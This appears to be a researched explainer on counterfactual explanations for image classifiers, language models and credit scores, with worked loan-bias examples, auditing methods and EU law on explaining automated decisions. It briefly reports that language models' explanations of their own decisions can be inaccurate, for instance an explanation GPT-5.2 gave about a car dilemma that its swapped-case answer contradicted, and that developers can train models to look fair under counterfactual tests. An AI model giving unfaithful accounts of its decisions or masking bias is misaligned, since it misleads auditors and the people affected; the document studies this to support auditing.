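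The diffusion model is very likely to remove invisible speckles, because it treats them as noise, but it keeps a raised corner of the mouth because that resembles something in its training images.

Step 2 is necessary because a classifier trained on clean photographs may give unreliable answers on noisy ones. If x is the clean value of a pixel and ε is the random noise, the noisy value is

> z = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

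where a is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. Rearranging gives the estimate of the clean value, with ε̂ as the model's guess at the noise:

> x̂ = (z − √(1 − a) · ε̂) / √a

Suppose x is 0.6, a is 0.64 and ε is 0.5. Then z is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model predicts noise of 0.4, the estimate is (0.78 − 0.24)/0.8 = 0.675, which is 0.075 too high. With heavier noise, at a = 0.04, the same error in the noise would make the estimate 0.49 too high. The classifier's guidance is therefore least reliable at the start, when the broad features of the new picture are formed. *FiRe* notes that errors in this one-step estimate can make the gradients unstable, and that changes can spread beyond the relevant part of the picture.

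Another method, ACE, reverses the order. It first looks for a small change that alters the classifier's decision, then uses the diffusion model to turn that change into something meaningful. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also start from such changes, but confine them to the region that matters most for the decision. They wanted to avoid using a second classifier trained to resist tiny changes, as some earlier methods did. The gradients of such a classifier look more meaningful, but they come from a different model than the one being explained.

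Researchers also have to replace the quality measures. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) uses a typical set. It measures validity by the flip rate, the share of pictures for which the classifier changes its decision. It measures proximity with LPIPS, which estimates how similar two pictures look to a person. For realism, it uses the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the whole collection of generated pictures with real ones, so a good result does not guarantee that any particular picture is realistic. None of these measures identifies what changed, so a person has to compare the two pictures to decide whether the difference is a smile, a wrinkle or the lighting.

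### The classifier's reasons or the generator's habits

A generative model keeps the search among realistic pictures, but it also influences what those pictures contain. Suppose a classifier detects smiles only from visible teeth. In the generator's training photographs, people who show their teeth also tend to have raised cheeks and narrowed eyes. The generated picture will probably have all three, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the eyes.

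According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), it can be difficult to tell whether a counterfactual image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's assumptions about images or a by-product of the search. The paper adds that a very realistic image may obscure the evidence that the classifier used. In practice, standard methods used to change a smile, eye colour or hair often change clothing or the background too, according to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025).

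The generator can also fail to produce an informative picture. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the user switch concepts in a picture on or off while respecting the correlations between features. This is sensible if the aim is a plausible picture. But if the generator's training data included almost no women with beards, a method that follows such correlations may be unable to add a beard to a woman's face. The user will then not find out how the classifier treats unusual people.

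One response is to define faithfulness more strictly. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions: the picture must be realistic, slightly different versions of it must also get the new decision, and the change must follow the most direct route across the classifier's local boundary. The loan example shows that the last condition is debatable. The most direct route is along (2, 1), so the L2 answer, which raises both income and savings, fully meets the condition. Raising income alone is equally valid and easier to understand, but its direction scores only 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match.

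Because nobody can check these conditions exactly for photographs, the paper uses approximate tests. In one, the researchers retrain the classifier and check whether the same picture also changes the new version's decision. A speckle pattern that exploits one network's exact weights will probably fail, so the test helps detect invisible noise. It is less useful for detecting changes the generator tends to make, since a picture with a new smile, shirt and background would probably change the retrained classifier's decision too. The test could also reject a picture that reveals a real peculiarity of the original classifier, which may be what the user wanted to find.

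A different response is to leave the classifier out, as *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) does. It starts from two collections of medical images, such as one of healthy people and one of patients. It separates what the collections share from what is typical of each, then swaps only the typical part. The result does not depend on a classifier's mistakes, which helps someone studying the disease. But it shows how the two collections differ, and a hospital's classifier may have learned something else, such as a mark that one scanner leaves on its images.

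### Editing a text

For text, the traditional approach is to change words and run the model again. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, describe two common versions. In one, a program swaps important words, such as "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and tests whether each swap changes the decision. In the other, a separate language model writes the altered texts to test. Both need only black-box access to the model and produce results that are easy to read.

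The hard part is showing that an edit is the smallest. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 200,000 ways to replace one word in a 20-word sentence and about 19 billion ways to replace two, before counting insertions and deletions. Most of these edits produce nonsense, but a program has to detect which ones do.

Text also has no obvious unit of distance. A common measure counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, then divides by the length of the longer text. If the edits are counted in words, deleting "not" from "the film was not good" gives a distance of 1/5. Changing "the film was good" to "the film was great" gives a distance of 1/4. By this measure, reversing the verdict is a smaller change than strengthening it. Researchers therefore often add a measure of similarity in meaning, which again comes from a trained model.

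### Asking a language model about its own decisions

A large language model can both classify a text and rewrite it, so a user can ask it to rewrite the text in a way that would change its classification. Researchers call the result a self-generated counterfactual explanation. Producing one requires no gradients, search or access to the model's internals. A user can easily test it by submitting the rewritten text in a new conversation and checking whether the classification changes.

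Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this test on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They used six datasets, including film reviews, census profiles and school mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, the model had to rewrite the question so that its answer would rise by a given number between 1 and 10.

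In one problem, Ken puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then adds enough gummy worms to double the total. A Llama model correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and the model answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

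The table shows how often the rewritten text led to the requested answer for the four larger models. The last column repeats the mathematics test without starting a new conversation, so the model could still see its first answer and the request:

| Model | Film reviews | Income | Mathematics | Mathematics, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | 94% | 67% | 13% | 61% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 98% | 53% | 0% | 86% |
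| Gemma, 27 billion | 99% | 100% | 6% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion | 92% | 34% | 3% | 54% |

The mathematics test is much harder than the others because the model has to produce an exact number rather than choose among a few categories. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also asked for the answer alone, without written working, so the low figures partly measure arithmetic ability. The last column is more worrying for anyone who relies on such explanations, because a request made earlier in the conversation clearly affected the answers to mathematics problems, which it should not do. A chatbot's confirmation of its own counterfactual in the same conversation is therefore weak evidence that the counterfactual is correct.

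Asking the models to name the decisive words first and then change only those had mixed effects. For Llama 70B, it reduced the success rate from 90% to 47% on hypothetical decisions about matters such as loans and medical treatment.

### Valid or close, but rarely both

Mayne and colleagues asked whether a model's own counterfactuals are also close to the original. Closeness is nearly impossible to measure in free text, so they went back to tables and built three small datasets, each containing every possible combination of its features. The income dataset, for example, has 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so it covers 1,920 people. The researchers described each person in words and asked the language model whether that person earned more than $50,000. With an answer for every person, they knew exactly where the model's prediction changed and could look up the nearest counterfactual.

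They then asked each of seven models for its own counterfactuals in two ways. First, they asked for a change that would alter the decision. Second, they asked for the smallest such change and explained how they would measure distance. On the income data, 97.1% of the answers to the first request were valid on average, but only 36.3% of the answers to the second.

The valid answers to the simple request usually changed the input far more than necessary. Mayne and colleagues measured this by the excess distance, which is the distance to the model's answer minus the distance to the nearest counterfactual, as a fraction of the dataset's span. For OpenAI's o3, the average excess was 0.16 on the income data, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with five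 bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer is valid, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about where the model's prediction changes.

When asked for the smallest change, o3 succeeded only about 40% of the time, but when it did, it overshot by only 0.01 or 0.02. Across all models and datasets, 14.9% of the answers to this request matched a nearest counterfactual exactly, compared with 2.9% for the simple request.

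Mayne and colleagues checked several possible explanations for the failures, including unstable decisions and an inability to calculate distance. When they put the income question to Llama 70B in 50 different wordings, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, which suggests that unstable decisions were not the main cause. Difficulty calculating distance also seems unlikely, since o3 correctly picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. The written reasoning of one DeepSeek model suggests a more likely cause. In the 30 examples they read, the reasoning compared distances competently but never considered the model's own likely decision, and it referred to "the model" as if that were another program. Explicit instructions to predict its own decisions raised the model's success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

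These datasets have only two to four features, so the task is about as easy as it can be. Complexity is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, though newer models may not fail in the same way.

### Results from 2026

Larger models do better, at least at changing their own decisions. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, compared ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 3% for the smallest Llama to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' table of results for the simple request, the larger model of a family also did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, with one tie, although they wrote that smaller models tended to do better.

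Mayne and colleagues tested both whether a rewrite changes the decision and whether it makes the smallest change needed to do so. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a review calls a film dull and predictable and says that it failed to engage the audience. The rewritten review calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. This changes the verdict but doesn't show whether changing just one of the three criticisms would have been enough.

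Kalyvas and colleagues also compared the edits with passages that people had marked as important for the decision. When the models had to identify the decisive words before editing, their edits were smaller and matched the human markings better, but did not change the decision more reliably. Judging these explanations by how sensible they look can therefore be misleading.

Training can help with both goals at once. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters write several counterfactuals for each text. They scored these for changing the decision and for staying close to the original, then trained each model to prefer its best attempt over its worst. Across the four models and seven languages, the success rate rose by an average of 12.55% relative to ordinary prompting, and the texts stayed about as similar as before. The absolute gains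 are modest. For the smaller Gemma model, success rose from 62% to 68% on one dataset and from 53% to 60% on the other, so at least three in ten of its counterfactuals still failed.

For more recent commercial models, the best evidence concerns explanations in general. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a decision, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

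> gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or one third. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about how they decide, which fits poorly with the most pessimistic reading of the 2025 results.

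But for between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. The study did not ask models to find their own nearest counterfactuals, so it does not show whether newer models would do better at that task.

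### When the same question gets different answers

All these tests treat a decision as fixed, but a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore not definitive evidence about an explanation. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake half the time, however the question is worded. If a user sees the mistake, makes an irrelevant edit and tries again, half the time the edit will appear to have fixed it.

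The remedy is to repeat the question and compare rates. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do this for behaviour that nobody planted or predicted. Their system runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations. A second model picks out surprising responses, and an automated investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and runs the model again on each version.

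In one case, a user asked the model Gemma 3 to explain a short animation program. It contained a function that multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. The mistake came mostly from the names of the inputs, "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the program does, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses.

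This is a counterfactual explanation in a loose sense, since the edit changes how often something happens instead of flipping a single decision. The user therefore has to choose a threshold for how large a change counts. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it moves by at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

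They also tested whether looking inside the model could replace such experiments. Another language model predicted which edits would matter, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved the predictions. Training the examined model to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour worked better, and the improvement carried over to kinds of prompts it had not trained on.

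Such training can also alter the behaviour that the model is supposed to describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers A when the prompt contains a hint and B when it does not. After training on explanations of this behaviour, the model answers B either way, so the explanation it learned is no longer true. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it is simpler for anyone who can run the model to make the edit and see what happens.

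## What an auditor can conclude

An auditor who changes an input, reruns the model and gets a different decision has proved that the change reverses that decision. In the running example, the model refuses the applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2, but approves the same application with an income of 4. Anyone with access to the same version of the model can repeat the test.

Two more units of savings would also have been enough, so an auditor cannot conclude from the result that only income could have helped. The same change may do nothing for someone else. For example, an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 2 still scores −4 after gaining a unit of income. The test also does not show that the refusal was wrong, because it includes no information about whether the applicant would have repaid.

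### A bias that the nearest answer leaves out

Suppose the bank adds a term for sex to its score:

> score = 2I + S + 1.5G − 10

G is 1 for men and 0 for women. The applicant is a woman, so her score is still −2. Changing only her sex would raise it to −0.5, and she would still be refused. The nearest counterfactual under the L1 distance is one more unit of income, and an auditor who has only that answer learns nothing about the new term.

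The term changes the decision in other cases. The bank refuses a woman with an income of 3.5 and savings of 2, who scores −1, but approves a man with the same finances, who scores 0.5. For every woman refused with a score of at least −1.5 but below 0, the bank would also approve a man with the same finances. With equal savings, a woman needs 0.75 more income than a man to be approved.

Even for the woman at −1, a tool that returns the nearest counterfactual would probably return one that changes her income and not her sex, because she needs only half a unit more income. Under the Gower distance, with incomes ranging from 0 to 10, that change is a twentieth as large as a change of sex.

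Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to contest a decision with any counterfactual that would have reversed it, because no distance measure is authoritative enough to determine which ones count. They require that the decision-maker is not allowed to use the changed feature, and that the decision depends on it robustly enough to justify a review. If lenders may not use sex, the woman at −1 has a strong case. The woman at −2 would have been refused even as a man, but she can point out that a man with her finances would have needed only 0.25 more income, while she needed 1.

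Testing one attribute at a time can also miss a bias. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who would still be rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but not if she were a white man. The loan score would do this if it also gave white applicants 1.5 points. A black woman who scores −2 would still be rejected with −0.5 if either attribute changed, but she would be approved with 1 if both did. To cover every combination of changes, an auditor needs three tests for two yes-or-no attributes and 31 for five.

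### Settings for advice, settings for audits

Marking sex as unchangeable is sensible for advice, but it removes G from the search. A tool with this setting could produce 10,000 counterfactuals for the bank's applicants and none of them would change sex, but the auditor would learn from this only how someone had configured the tool. The same applies to a solver's proof that no answer exists.

To audit for sex discrimination, the auditor should allow sex to change, keep everything else fixed, and then repeat the test with other protected attributes and their combinations. The auditor should also be careful with plausibility limits, because if the bank's records contain few women with high incomes, a filter may reject the comparisons the audit needs.

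### Testing pairs directly

An auditor who already knows which attribute to test doesn't need a search. In a paired test, the auditor submits each case twice, changing only that attribute, and compares the results. This takes two queries per case and needs no distance measure, gradient or ground-truth labels. Five women with savings of 2 would give these results:

| Income | Score as a woman | Score as a man | Does the decision change? |
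|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −2.5 | No |
| 2.5 | −3 | −1.5 | No |
| 3 | −2 | −0.5 | No |
| 3.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 3.75 | −0.5 | 1 | Yes |

If the auditor receives only decisions, the test reveals the bias in two of the five cases. Every pair's scores differ by 1.5 points, so an auditor who could see the scores would have needed only one pair to find the bias.

A test that finds no changed decisions is harder to interpret. Suppose the decision would change for 1% of applicants. The chance that 100 randomly chosen pairs include none of these applicants is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 pairs, it falls to about 5%. Choosing applicants near the approval threshold finds such cases faster, but their share in the test is then a poor estimate of their share among all applicants.

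The auditor should also test the effect of changing sex in both directions. As Huang and Grote note, one person's result does not show that a model discriminates against a whole group. Some rejected men might have been approved if they had been women. Conversely, a model that treats two groups alike on average can still treat one person differently because of their sex.

Paired tests miss indirect discrimination. Suppose the bank deletes G and instead gives 1.5 points to people who have never worked part-time, most of whom are men. Changing the recorded sex now has no effect because the model doesn't use it, but the model may still favour men. Huang and Grote mention postcodes, which can stand in for race in segregated areas. To find such effects, the auditor has to compare results for real groups and judge whether the bank has a legitimate reason to use the feature.

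When a counterfactual changes someone's sex, it can also be unclear which other features should stay the same. A record that lists the person as a wife makes little sense after the change, but correcting that entry means changing a second feature. Huang and Grote call the question of when such a change demonstrates discrimination "technically, metaphysically, and legally complex".

### Comparing the options of whole groups

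An auditor can also ask whether one group needs larger changes than another to get approval. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, which summarises recourse for a whole population in a small set of rules. For the bank, a rule might be "if the applicant is under 30 and rents, raise income by one unit". AReS looks for rules that work, require only small changes and are short enough to read. It needs only black-box access, and comparing the rules for different groups can expose a bias. But a short list of rules cannot fit everybody, as the low validity of AReS in the CEL benchmark suggests.

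*GLOBE-CE* (2023) relaxes one restriction of such methods by letting each person in a group move a different distance along a common direction of change. In the loan example, the direction could be "more income". The five women in the table need between 0.25 and 2 units, averaging 1.05. Of five men with the same finances, the bank already approves two, and the other three need an average of 0.75 units. The comparison points to a bias even with sex marked as unchangeable. But it understates that bias, because the averages differ by only 0.3 units, while each refused man needs 0.75 units less than the woman with the same finances.

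Other group measures can miss this bias altogether. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, use two measures that came from FACTS, a framework for auditing models. Both start from the effectiveness of a change a for a group G of refused people:

> eff(a, G) = (number of people in G whom the model approves after a) / (number of people in G)

"Equal effectiveness" requires that a set of changes help similar shares of both groups. "Equal choice" requires that both groups have the same number of changes that work for at least a chosen share of their members. For the same five women and five men, the results are:

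| Change | Refused women approved | Refused men approved |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of income | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| One more unit of savings | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Ezzeddine and colleagues allow a difference of up to 10 percentage points, so the biased model passes the test of equal effectiveness. If a change must work for at least half of a group to count, each group has one such change, so the model also passes the test of equal choice. Both measures exclude people the bank has already approved. The bias gets two of the men approved, so only the men with the weakest finances remain in the comparison.

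Ezzeddine and colleagues assume that the model is fair and train a program to generate changes that serve both groups equally well, rather than using the measures to audit the model. The program's reward rises when more people can get approval and falls when the groups' success rates differ or the changes are large. One version also aims for individual fairness by letting each person choose the easiest change that works for them, while giving both groups an equal number of widely useful changes. The researchers train the underlying models to be fair first, because balanced explanations could otherwise hide an unfair model. An auditor should therefore not treat balanced output from such a program as evidence that a model is fair.

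A gap between groups can also appear when the model does not use sex. If the women who apply have lower incomes than the men, they will need larger increases on average. This may still be a serious problem, but removing a term from the score would not fix it. An auditor will usually need both group comparisons, which measure the gap, and paired tests, which check whether changing only an applicant's sex changes the result.

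### When the company supplies the evidence

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack et al., 2021) showed that developers can train models to look fair under counterfactual tests. A company can also mislead without changing its model, by picking convenient explanations from many valid ones. Auditors should therefore choose the cases themselves and run the version of the model that makes the real decisions.

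Individuals rarely have that kind of access. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own what-if questions. They discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. It would have been useful for Behm to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. It could also be true that a doctorate would have helped, but knowing that could be useless to him.

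A person may not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote also suggest case workers who understand both the model and the law. The limit on questions exists because a large number of answers could reveal the model or private data, but it also makes a person more likely to run out of questions before finding the problem.

### Whether the decision was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways a decision can be wrong. Suppose a bank lends only to people with more than a 90% chance of repaying. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, the decision is wrong in the first sense, because the bank wants to know who will repay. But if people with that applicant's recorded features repay only 80% of the time, the refusal was correct under the bank's rule. A decision is wrong in the second sense only if the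 model misjudges that probability or the records are incorrect, and the error changes the decision.

A nearest counterfactual is weak evidence of either error. The original loan model refuses an applicant with an income of 3.9 and savings of 2, who scores −0.2, but would approve the same applicant with an income of 4. If such a small difference should not matter, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this kind of argument establishes only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant. It does not establish even that when the small difference is a good reason for a different decision. For example, a lender may refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old because only the older one can legally take out the loan.

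They reach similar conclusions about LIME and Anchors. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raises the predicted chance of repayment. This looks suspicious, but it shows only that some estimates for nearby cases are wrong. Anchors finds a few feature values that are almost enough to determine the decision for similar cases. These values may conflict with what a person considers a good reason, but the error could again be in a nearby case rather than the one being explained.

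This paper's proofs cover three explanation methods, each combined with a particular rule of thumb. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) makes the broader claim that people cannot use popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision was wrong, citing research by three people in Germany that is almost certainly this paper. The researchers deliberately set discrimination aside, and a paired test that changes only sex can still support a complaint that the bank used sex at all, even if doing so made its predictions more accurate.

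Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three stronger kinds of evidence. One is predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a bank could have trained any of 100 equally good models, and 65 of them refuse an applicant while 35 approve. At least 35 of the models are wrong whichever decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this person. This is a good reason to review the decision, but it doesn't show whether refusal or approval is correct. Agreement wouldn't prove much either, because all 100 models learned from the same data and could share a mistake.

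A decision can also be wrong because it was based on an incorrect record. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual that includes this ratio would reveal the mistake, but the tool might return one that doesn't. Showing Aisha her record is simpler and more reliable.

The remaining kind is evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and a version history of the essay. A counterfactual search would not suggest these, because it can change only the features that the model uses. But a counterfactual can still help an auditor work out what outside evidence to look for. In another example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that a vegan named Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not if he ate meat. The usual reason for such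 a link is a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. The counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet, and his medical history explains why the link between diet and fatigue probably doesn't apply to him.

### Five systems

How much an auditor can find out also depends on the type of system:

| System | What a tool can search | Access needed | What stays unexamined |
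|---|---|---|---|
| Linear credit score | All listed changes, with proof if none works | The formula, or scores for a few test cases | Stand-ins for protected attributes, errors in records, whether refused people would have repaid |
| Boosted trees | All combinations of thresholds, if the model is small enough | The trees for exact answers, otherwise queries | With queries alone, rules that affect few people |
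| Unsupervised fraud detector | Changes that make a flagged payment look normal | Scores, and for some methods the reference data | Whether payments were fraudulent, and which frauds it missed |
| Deep image classifier | Realistic edits that a generator can produce | Usually gradients and a suitable generator | Anything the generator cannot draw or changes by accident |
| Language model that ranks CVs | Edits to the text | Permission to submit CVs many times | Most possible wordings, and other sets of competing CVs |

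**The linear credit score** is the easiest to audit. An auditor who has the formula can read off the 1.5 points for men. If the model returns only scores, four queries are enough to find the weights of the three features. The applicant scores −2 as she is, 0 with one more unit of income, −1 with one more unit of savings, and −0.5 as a man. The differences from her original score give the weights 2, 1 and 1.5. Once the auditor knows the weights, they learn nothing more about the model from further counterfactuals, although these may help applicants.

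**Boosted trees** add up the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A bias can be confined to a single branch. For example, one tree might subtract 1.5 points only from women with incomes between 3.2 and 3.3, and a paired test that includes no such women would miss it. An auditor who has the trees can list every split that uses sex. If there are none, the model cannot use sex directly. Otherwise, the auditor could in principle use an integer programme to search for two applicants who differ only in sex and get different decisions, though this may take too long on a large model.

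**The fraud detector** allows a search in either direction, from a flagged payment to the nearest normal one, or from a normal payment to the smallest change that triggers an alarm. A paired test works if the data include an attribute such as nationality. But without confirmed cases of fraud, the auditor cannot calculate how often the alarms are right. If the detector flags one nationality twice as often as others, the alarms might be equally accurate for everyone or mostly false for that group. Explanations of flagged payments also leave out frauds that raised no alarm.

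The image classifier's input has no column for sex or age that an auditor could change. A generator can make a face look older, but it may also change the lighting or clothes, so a different decision does not prove that age was the cause. Simple edits are more conclusive. If an auditor suspects that a hospital's classifier relies on a mark left by one scanner, they can cover the mark and run the classifier again. This requires no generator, but it only works for marks that someone already suspects.

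An auditor needs to test the language model repeatedly because its ranking can vary from run to run. Suppose they submit a CV 30 times with a man's name and 30 times with a woman's, and the model shortlists the man's version 18 times and the woman's 12 times. The gap is 20 percentage points, but the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the gap, is about 13 points, so the result is weak evidence that the name affects shortlisting. With 300 runs of each version, the standard error would be only 4 points, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

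A finding from one CV applies only to that CV and the competitors it was tested against, so testing many different CVs is usually more informative than running the same one thousands of times. Names can also suggest age, class or ethnicity, so the auditor should use several pairs of names. Asking the model why it preferred a candidate can't replace these tests, because its explanation may be wrong.

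### What the law requires

None of the main European rules on explaining automated decisions requires counterfactuals, though the EU's highest court has suggested a similar kind of explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

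The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The explanation must enable people to contest the decision. According to SCL's summary, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the court added that it "could be appropriate" to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, but it did not require this. A few what-if examples could provide this information without a search for the nearest counterfactual.

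The case also shows why people may need to check an explanation. The information the customer received indicated very good credit, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this right to credit scores in four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that when a company accepted or rejected a customer because of a score, SCHUFA must explain its rating of each data type and the relative weight of those ratings. SCHUFA cannot avoid this duty just by calling its method a trade secret. SCHUFA still won its appeals, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden, which must examine each score. The ratings and weights that Rijo describes are closer to a list of feature importance than to a counterfactual.

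New consumer credit rules have applied since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles, when a credit assessment involves automated processing, borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also ask for human intervention, give their own view and request a review. The relevant GDPR rules are narrower because they cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court of Justice reads this broadly and includes credit scores that largely determine a lender's decision.

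Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects a person. Such systems include those for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness, though the credit category excludes fraud detection. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces the article, which doesn't mention counterfactuals.

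It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86. In July 2026, the EU postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, except for one provision. It does not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, also says that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their dates.

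But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore argue that a rejected job applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 86 yet. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right, and *Right to explanation*, a legal blog post, concludes that the GDPR leaves it limited scope.

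Freiesleben and colleagues argue that, beyond an explanation, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to see the data used about them, try alternative inputs, learn how much equally good models disagree, and submit further evidence. The Court of Justice confirmed that people must be able to check their data, but the other entitlements go beyond the rulings described here.

Public authorities have stronger powers than individuals. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain from a company all the information it needs for its work. The amended AI Act lets public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law request documentation about AI systems through the market surveillance authority. Documents may show that a model uses sex as an input, but a paired test still requires someone to run the model.
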